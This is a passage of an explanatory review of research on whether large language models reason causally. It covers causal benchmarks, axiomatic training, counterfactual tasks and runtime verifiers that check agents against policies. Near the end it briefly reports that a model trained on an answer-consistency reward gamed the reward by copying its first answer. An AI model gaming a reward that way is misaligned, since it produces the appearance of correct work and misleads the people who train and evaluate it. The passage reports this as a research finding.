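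Sharma and Zečević brought the two sides together in "Are Large Language Models Simply Causal Parrots?", a workshop at the large AI conference AAAI 2024. According to AIhub's *#AAAI2024 workshops round-up 2* (2024), Lampinen thought existing models probably did not meet the conditions for learning general causal strategies. Kıcıman argued the models could be useful even without fully general causal abilities. Some participants left convinced that the models were causal parrots, and others thought it too early to say.

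Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) sided largely with the sceptics in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models: Reality or Mirage?* They distinguish retrieving causal knowledge (level 1) from deducing new causal knowledge (level 2). To separate the two, they wrote questions from news published after January 2024, later than the training data of the four models they tested. All four did much worse on these questions than on older tests. Claude 3 Opus, among the best models of the time, scored under 70 per cent on the harder version of the new test. But that version also contained misleading causal claims, so the drop may not be entirely due to the news being new to the models.

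Chi and colleagues also base an argument on how language models work. A model predicts each word from the words before it, and word order often differs from the order of cause and effect. This shows that predicting words does not guarantee causal understanding, but it leaves open whether a model can acquire such understanding while learning to predict.

### Rewriting familiar problems

Sharma helped to measure how much language models depend on having met a problem before. In *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, Sharma among them, rewrote problems from existing tests automatically. Their system first turns a problem into computer code. A school problem about selling eggs becomes:

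remainder = eggs − breakfast eggs − muffin eggs

sales = remainder × price

The system then changes the code, a language model puts the change into words, and running the new code gives the right answer. Some changes, such as new numbers or irrelevant information, keep the method of solution the same. Harder changes add a statement that revises an earlier fact, such as the number of eggs used for muffins. The researchers took the idea from Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which ranks questions about associations, interventions and counterfactuals by difficulty.

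Most of the models, from the GPT, Llama and Phi families, solved about 95 per cent of the original school problems. Accuracy fell by around 10 per cent for nearly all of them when only the numbers changed, and by more when a statement revised an earlier fact. Extra steps do not explain the larger drops, because accuracy was lower on revised problems with three steps than on original problems with seven. The researchers also used CLadder, a test that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. Each problem describes a causal graph and some probabilities in words and has a yes-or-no question about them. Adding a counterfactual lowered accuracy on CLadder by about 20 per cent.

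These losses indicate some reliance on memory. But the models kept most of their accuracy when the numbers changed, so memorized answers can account for only a small part of the original scores on the school problems. Most models also improved considerably when the prompt included rewritten examples alongside the originals, which suggests that the unfamiliar form of the questions caused some of the mistakes.

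### How the models of 2026 do

Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) designed *CausalFlip* so that relying on similar wording leads to wrong answers. One question asks whether higher umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon. A second, worded almost the same but with the opposite answer, asks whether the monsoon causes both. Without extra training, Llama-3.2-3B got between 53 and 63 per cent right, where guessing would give 50. They tested only this very small model, so the result is weak evidence about the best current systems.

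Recent models regularly score above 90 per cent on CLadder, but in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning. When they deleted the causal graph and background conditions from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even without the probabilities needed to calculate an answer, the models stayed well above chance. For many questions, comparing the first two probabilities in the text is enough to get the right answer. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached 87 per cent using superficial features of the wording.

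Clarke and colleagues conclude that the language models probably learned such patterns from published CLadder questions. On CounterBench, a similar test from another group, leading models scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent, about the same as guessing. But the random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1 per cent on CounterBench. Language models that had learned the same patterns should have done well there too, so they must be relying on something else.

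*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) avoids published questions by generating new causal systems, each with a story and a table of data. The models could write and run code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1 per cent of the tasks with a yes-or-no or similar answer on an exam modelled on real datasets, and 90.4 per cent of such tasks on a harder exam. Every model worked out the causal graph from the story almost perfectly.

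The models had more trouble with questions that could not be answered from the data. An unrecorded common cause can make it impossible to calculate an effect from any amount of data, and the right response is then to decline to give an estimate. The most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be calculated when it could not. Some models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals also contained the true value less than 95 per cent of the time, usually because the intervals were too narrow. Such unjustified confidence may do more harm to someone relying on the analysis than an obvious mistake would.

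When a story describes the causes, the model doesn't have to discover them. In *ACED* (2026), Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested models without that help. They asked models to find out why a simulated greenhouse, bioreactor or other system was producing less, and to recommend a fix. Each system had about 25 controls, and the model could run 15 experiments. The researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses was not reliable. To pass, a model had to recover at least 90 per cent of the best fix's benefit and give a largely correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43 per cent of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 per cent.

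Success depended heavily on the causal structure. The table shows how often the recommended fix worked, whether or not the explanation was right. Each figure comes from three attempts at each of six systems.

| What made the problem hard | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-6.1 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 83 | 61 |
| A control improves the reported outcome but not the real one | 78 | 72 |
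| The right control works only within a range of doses | 72 | 61 |
| A confounded variable looks like a cause | 61 | 61 |
| Selection has filtered the records | 56 | 50 |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 56 | 39 |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61 | 50 |
| Two independent causes both need fixing | 6 | 0 |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 6 | 0 |

The models can thus often find causes that they could not have looked up, even where confounding or selection misleads, so they do more than parrot their training data. Their main weakness is choosing which experiments to run. Models recommended a working fix in 95 per cent of the cases where they had tried it, and many scored close to 100 per cent when the question named the comparison to make. Poor record-keeping also explains some failures, since GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 41 to 56 per cent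 when it could see the full history of its experiments instead of only its own notes and the latest result.

### The argument from scale

Language models acquired these abilities while their developers focused on making them larger and better at prediction. Inouye, Aragam and Kocaoglu (2026) organized a workshop in Tangier in May, *Causality in the Age of AI Scaling*, on the challenge this posed to their own field. They observed that recent breakthroughs had come overwhelmingly from scaling up simple predictive training without explicit causal models. They asked whether causal abilities can "emerge from scale alone" and, if not, what explicit causal modelling can add.

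The hard exam in CausalDS gives some idea of how quickly the models improved. On tasks with yes-or-no or similar answers, GPT-5.5 passed 69.0 per cent and GPT-6 Astra passed 90.4 per cent. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 65.2 per cent of these tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 85.4 per cent. But the Chinese model Kimi K3 did worse than the earlier K2.6. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of scale, because developers also change their data and training methods between models.

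Still, the progress is strong evidence against the idea that engineers must build causal structure into a model before it can handle causal questions. The progress is also compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which doesn't specify how a robust agent acquires its causal model. But high scores on causal questions don't establish robustness in Sharma's original sense. A model could explain confounding perfectly and still rely on a spurious marker when it classifies an X-ray.

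Explicit causal methods keep an advantage where an exact procedure exists. Leban and colleagues used DoWhy, the library that Sharma co-led, to determine which average effects the data could identify, the judgement that language models most often got wrong. On the ACED questions that state what to find out, a classical algorithm for choosing experiments scored 96 per cent and the best language model scored 94. In the repair tasks, ranking the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then testing them fixed 51 per cent of the systems, against 53 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. A language model that can write code could run such procedures itself.

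## Can causal training and checking make language models' reasoning reliable?

Sharma and his co-authors have tried to make language models reason more reliably by training them on rules of causal reasoning and by checking their reasoning against explicit rules while they work. Training has let small models beat much larger ones on narrow causal tests, but the gains shrink as the problems become less like the training examples. Checking has brought large gains on practical tasks, where the rules are usually not about cause and effect.

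### Teaching a rule by example

Axiomatic training teaches a model a causal rule by showing it a great many short examples of the rule at work. Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, which Sharma co-wrote, began with transitivity: if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Their formal version allows for other variables Z that stay fixed:

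(X → A | Z) and (A → Y | Z) together imply (X → Y | Z).

Here X → Y | Z means that an intervention on X can change the probability of Y while Z stays the same. The axiom can fail if two effects cancel exactly, as when a drug raises blood pressure through a hormone and lowers it directly by the same amount. The researchers therefore assume a "stable" system, which rules out such cancellations. In the experiments, Z is always empty.

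Each training example describes some arrows in words, asks a question and gives the answer. One might read, "EX causes T. T causes 9. 9 causes W. Does EX cause W?" The names are random characters. Applying the axiom to the first two sentences shows that EX causes 9, and applying it again shows that EX causes W, so the answer is yes. A program can draw the graph, write the sentences and work out the answer, so 175,000 examples were easy to produce.

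If the middle arrow is reversed, so that 9 causes T, no path of arrows leads from EX to W any more, and the answer becomes no. A model that had learned only that names early in the text cause names later in the text would get the first question right and this one wrong, so the training set needs arrows in both directions. Random names keep the model from tying answers to particular words, and chains of three to six variables make it apply the axiom a varying number of times. In a test that mixed these difficulties, a model trained only on forward chains got 78 per cent of the three-variable questions right, while models that had also seen reversed arrows got nearly all of them right.

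The same recipe works for d-separation. An example question is whether B and M are d-separated in the graph B → K ← Q → M. If nothing is held fixed, the answer is yes, because two arrows meet at K and block the path. Holding K fixed opens the path, so the answer is no. If both K and Q are held fixed, the answer is yes again, because Q blocks the path.

Vashishtha and his co-authors trained a model with 67 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from scratch on such examples alone. The smallest model they compared it with, Microsoft's Phi-3, had 3.8 billion. They kept longer chains, longer names, shuffled sentences and branching graphs out of the training data to use as tests. They also describe completely reversed chains as new to the model, although one of their training sets contained about 12,000 of them. The table gives accuracy in per cent for this 2024 comparison, in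 which the larger models' prompts included no worked examples. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

| Test | Small model | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity, mixed difficulties, 6 variables | 86 | 85 | 76 | 79 |
| Transitivity, mixed difficulties, 9 variables | 76 | 90 | 74 | 79 |
| Transitivity, branching graph, 5 variables | 88 | 95 | 74 | 83 |
| Transitivity, branching graph, 12 variables | 68 | 86 | 71 | 80 |
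| d-separation, branching graph, 5 variables | 70 | 53 | – | – |
| d-separation, branching graph, 12 variables | 52 | 52 | – | – |

The small model clearly learned something more general than its examples, since it could solve problems on branching graphs without having seen any in training. It also had no memorized facts to repeat, which counts against the strongest form of the "causal parrots" view. But its accuracy fell steadily as the graphs grew, and it was close to chance on the largest d-separation problems. The other models in the table are long out of date.

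### Does an 8B model nearly double frontier accuracy?

On his homepage, Sharma writes that axiomatic training has let a model with 8 billion parameters reach "nearly double the accuracy of frontier LLMs" on causal reasoning tasks. In the 2024 paper, the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) a model of that size, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on the same kind of examples. They tested it on their own d-separation questions and on two tests from other groups. CLEAR has questions about causal graphs, and Corr2Cause tests whether a model can tell which causal claims follow from a list of correlations.

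| Test | Llama before (%) | Llama after (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-separation, branching graph, 5 variables | 47 | 80 | 53 |
| CLEAR, yes-or-no questions | 60 | 70 | 63 |
| CLEAR, multiple choice | 33 | 50 | 37 |
| Corr2Cause, accuracy | 67 | 70 | 64 |
| Corr2Cause, F1 score | 18 | 37 | 29 |

The F1 score is high only if a model finds most of the true claims without accepting many false ones. It did double, but compared with the same Llama model before training. Compared with GPT-4, the largest advantage in the table is a factor of one and a half, on questions about the very rule that the model had practised. On the tests from other groups the advantage was smaller, and GPT-4 was the only frontier model in these comparisons. The paper therefore supports a real improvement, though not the one on the homepage. (Its introduction also gives Llama's starting score on the yes-or-no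 questions as 30 per cent, where the results give 60.)

A model can also achieve high accuracy without learning the rule at all. Deshmukh and Gupta (2026), in *On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning*, fine-tuned Google's very small 270-million-parameter Gemma model on 50,000 examples of each rule. After training on transitivity, it answered "yes" to every question in all five standard test sets. After training on d-separation, it nearly always answered "no", and still scored 73.9 per cent because "no" was usually correct.

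Their remedy adds a penalty for answers that contradict the graph. The new model varied its answers, but its average of 70.4 per cent barely exceeds the 70.1 per cent that Gemma scored with no training. Its most impressive result was 97.9 per cent on branching graphs, where it answered "yes" only 17 times in 10,000 and always answering "no" would have scored 98 per cent. For transitivity, the penalty depends only on the probability of the correct answer, as the ordinary training loss does, so it is unclear why it should help. The study is a good reason to check how often a model gives each answer, but it provides little evidence about larger models, and the Llama results above don't look like a collapse.

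### Counterfactuals that a computer can check

Nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient who had not taken a drug, so real counterfactuals come without an answer key. A computer program can supply one, because it can run again with one input changed and everything else the same. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, again with Sharma, built questions on this idea. One of their programs takes a visible input x and a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8:

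- if x is above 15 and r is below 5, return x + r
- if x is above 15 and r is at least 5, return r × x
- otherwise, return r − x

Suppose the program ran with x = 20 and returned 23. What would it have returned with x = 10? The first step, abduction, is to infer the hidden number r from the result. Only r = 3 gives 23. The second step, intervention, is to set x to 10 and leave r unchanged. The third step, prediction, is to compute the new result, 3 − 10 = −7. Many earlier tests of "counterfactual" reasoning give all the needed information in the question, so a model can skip abduction and just solve a new problem.

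Strong models of 2025, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, did well when the researchers revealed r, but their accuracy fell by 25 to 40 per cent when it was hidden. The models typically went wrong at abduction. Some tried every possible value, some assumed a convenient one, and others got stuck on needless special cases. Larger Qwen models calculated more accurately but were no better at following the three steps.

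The researchers then compared two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions, which here came from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and gets a reward when the final answer is right. All the programs in the training data used simple if-else conditions. The table shows how often a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave the full set of correct answers.

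| Test programs | Before (%) | Supervised fine-tuning (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-else, as in training | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Longer if-else | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Several hidden numbers | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| While loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Imitation helped most on familiar programs and slightly hurt performance on while loops, which were absent from training. Reinforcement learning helped everywhere, and its benefits carried over to school word problems, where imitation failed. However, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did better on familiar programs after imitation than after reinforcement learning. The score of 8.1 per cent is also still poor. On the harder programs, the reinforcement-trained models usually followed the right three steps but made calculation mistakes.

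### Independent tests of causal training

Other groups have since found a similar difference between the two kinds of training. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to calculate seven causal quantities, such as the average effect of a treatment. They used Sharma's library, DoWhy, to help produce the example solutions. On the CaLM benchmark, the model scored 93.5 per cent after reinforcement learning and 70.2 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 scored 55.4 per cent.

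The comparison with o3 favours the trained model, because the researchers generated its training questions by the same method that produced the benchmark. Their tests with altered questions are more informative. When they removed the line that names the quantity to calculate, accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points on average for the model trained with reinforcement learning, but by 30.7 points for the one trained with supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement-trained model also scored 86.5 per cent on questions where the correct response was to say that necessary information was missing. Some models lacked this skill in CausalDS, but this model had been told in its prompt that information might be missing.

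*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) addressed the shortage of training material. A language model writes a small causal system as a program, then adds one variable at a time while software checks that the program still works. Running the program gives the correct answer to any question about an intervention or a counterfactual. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on systems of two, four, six and then eight variables, each time keeping only the model's own correct solutions as the next training data. This order worked better than training on only the easiest or only the hardest systems.

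On new systems with meaningless variable names, the model's accuracy rose from 14.7 to 39.2 per cent, close to the 44.7 per cent scored by OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5. On systems with medical names it rose from 18.3 to 31.1 per cent, while GPT-5.5 scored 60.9. A slightly larger and newer Qwen model reached 39.6 per cent on the medical systems without this training. The training thus taught a skill that transfers, but choosing a better model would have helped more on the medical systems. Astorga and colleagues caution that their results don't guarantee that a model has learned causal mechanisms that hold everywhere.

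### From training to checking

None of this training guarantees that a particular answer is correct. A verifier, a program or model that checks another model's work, could catch some of the remaining mistakes. *Teaching causal reasoning to language models*, the abstract of a December 2024 workshop talk, already proposed using axiomatic training to build verifiers, and Sharma now describes the training mainly as a way to do that. But the 2024 paper on axiomatic training tested its models on answering questions, not on checking another model's reasoning, and the verifiers in the main system his group has built since then are ordinary computer code.

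*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, including Sharma, 2026) checks a model's reasoning before the model has finished. It starts from a written policy, such as a shop's rules for its customer-service agents, and a strong language model turns each rule into a short program. For example, one rule requires the refund for a cancelled order to go back to the original payment method, so the program compares the refund account with the account used to pay.

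While the working model reasons, a copy of it periodically reads the text so far and extracts the facts that the checking programs need. The checks run in parallel and add almost no time if they find no errors. If the model's text breaks a rule, the system discards what the model wrote after that point, adds an explanation of the error and lets the model continue. The system holds any action that changes records until the checks pass. After five failed corrections, it gives no answer.

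A simple calculation shows when such checking helps. Suppose that at each step, a model that is following the rules breaks one with probability δ, and a model that has gone wrong recovers with probability γ. In the long run, the model follows the rules for a share γ/(γ + δ) of the time. If both probabilities are 5 per cent, it follows them half the time. Now add a verifier that catches 90 per cent of violations and raises no false alarms, with feedback that repairs half of the violations it catches. The chance of recovery at each step becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.455, and the share rises to 0.455/0.505, or about 90 per cent. False alarms can undo this benefit if the feedback causes a correct model to break the rules.

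The main test gave a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters customer-service tasks for a telephone company.

| Checks in use | Tasks completed correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2 |
| Rules from the written policy | 42.1 |
| Also rules found by studying the agent's mistakes | 71.1 |
| Also a list of the actions each request needs | 87.7 |

Most of the improvement came from checks that were not in the policy. For example, the policy allowed a refill of at most 2 gigabytes of data, while the test required exactly 2. Checks like this fit the agent to one test, so a company starting with only its written policy would probably see something closer to the ten-point gain. When the agent had to talk to a simulated customer, the full set of checks raised success from 24.6 to 55.3 per cent. On a harder travel-booking test, the stronger GPT-5.4 improved only from 55.0 to 57.7 per cent.

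With the same verifiers and number of attempts, checking along the way also solved more maze problems than checking only the final answer (97.9 per cent against 88.8). Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot ensure the verifiers catch every violation, especially when a policy leaves rules unstated. When a policy is vague, strict checks also block actions that would have been fine.

### Checking without an answer key

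A method called double counterfactual consistency needs neither rules nor correct answers. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), including Sharma, ask a model to solve a problem, solve it again with something changed, then undo the change and solve it a third time. The first and third answers should agree. In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions, of which a quarter are smart sets, an eighth are analogue and the rest are OLED, so 25 are OLED. If five more of the 40 are smart sets, the number of OLED sets falls to 20. When that change is undone, the model should answer 25 again.

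If the answers disagree, the model tries again. It took 3.97 attempts on average. On altered school problems from RE-IMAGINE, the method raised the accuracy of most of the small models tested. The Qwen models needed a version without worked examples, because the examples had disrupted their usual way of reasoning. On altered programming problems, the method helped the Llama models but made others worse. On the original school problems, it added little or nothing to the effect of worked examples.

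Checking whether a model's answers agree can accept a wrong answer, because a model can make the same mistake twice. It can also reject a correct one, as when a model correctly counted 14 bouncy balls, then failed to undo its own change properly and got 16. If agreement is used as a training reward, a model can earn the reward by copying its first answer, which Lin and colleagues observed when they deliberately trained a model for too long.

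### Is this still the same argument?

There is a good case that the work on language models continues the work on classifiers. Reading the order of names instead of the arrows is the same kind of shortcut as a classifier's reliance on the background of a photograph. Lin and colleagues describe the step from ordinary to counterfactual questions as a distribution shift. The remedies are also similar, because in both people state something that they don't trust the model to learn from examples alone. CACM, the algorithm for classifiers, turns a person's statement about the data into a training constraint, and interwhen turns a written policy into a check.

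The case against continuity is that interwhen's rules need not be causal. A classifier's causal graph shows which correlations should survive a change of hospital, but the refund rule describes no cause. If a shop adopted the opposite rule, the verifier would enforce it just as well. interwhen's results therefore support explicit rules, causal or not, and would be just as good if Sharma were wrong about causality.

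Axiomatic training lies somewhere between the two. Its subject is causal, but once the examples are in symbols, answering a transitivity question only requires checking whether a path of arrows connects two names. The same training could teach a relation such as "is taller than", and Vashishtha and his co-authors suggest extending it to deductive logic. A causal graph for the X-rays described how those images came about, but the graphs in axiomatic training are part of the questions and don't describe how the model's training text came about.

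The agenda of the April 2026 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl contains both strands. One topic is the "verification of causal statements from LLMs", in which causality is still the thing to check. Another question still on the agenda is whether the models' abilities are causal reasoning or "simply a result of dataset memorization". This is a new form of the old question of whether a classifier relies on something that will hold when the problem changes. Answering it the way it was answered for classifiers would require a causal account of how the training text produces the shortcuts, and none of these training or checking methods starts from one.
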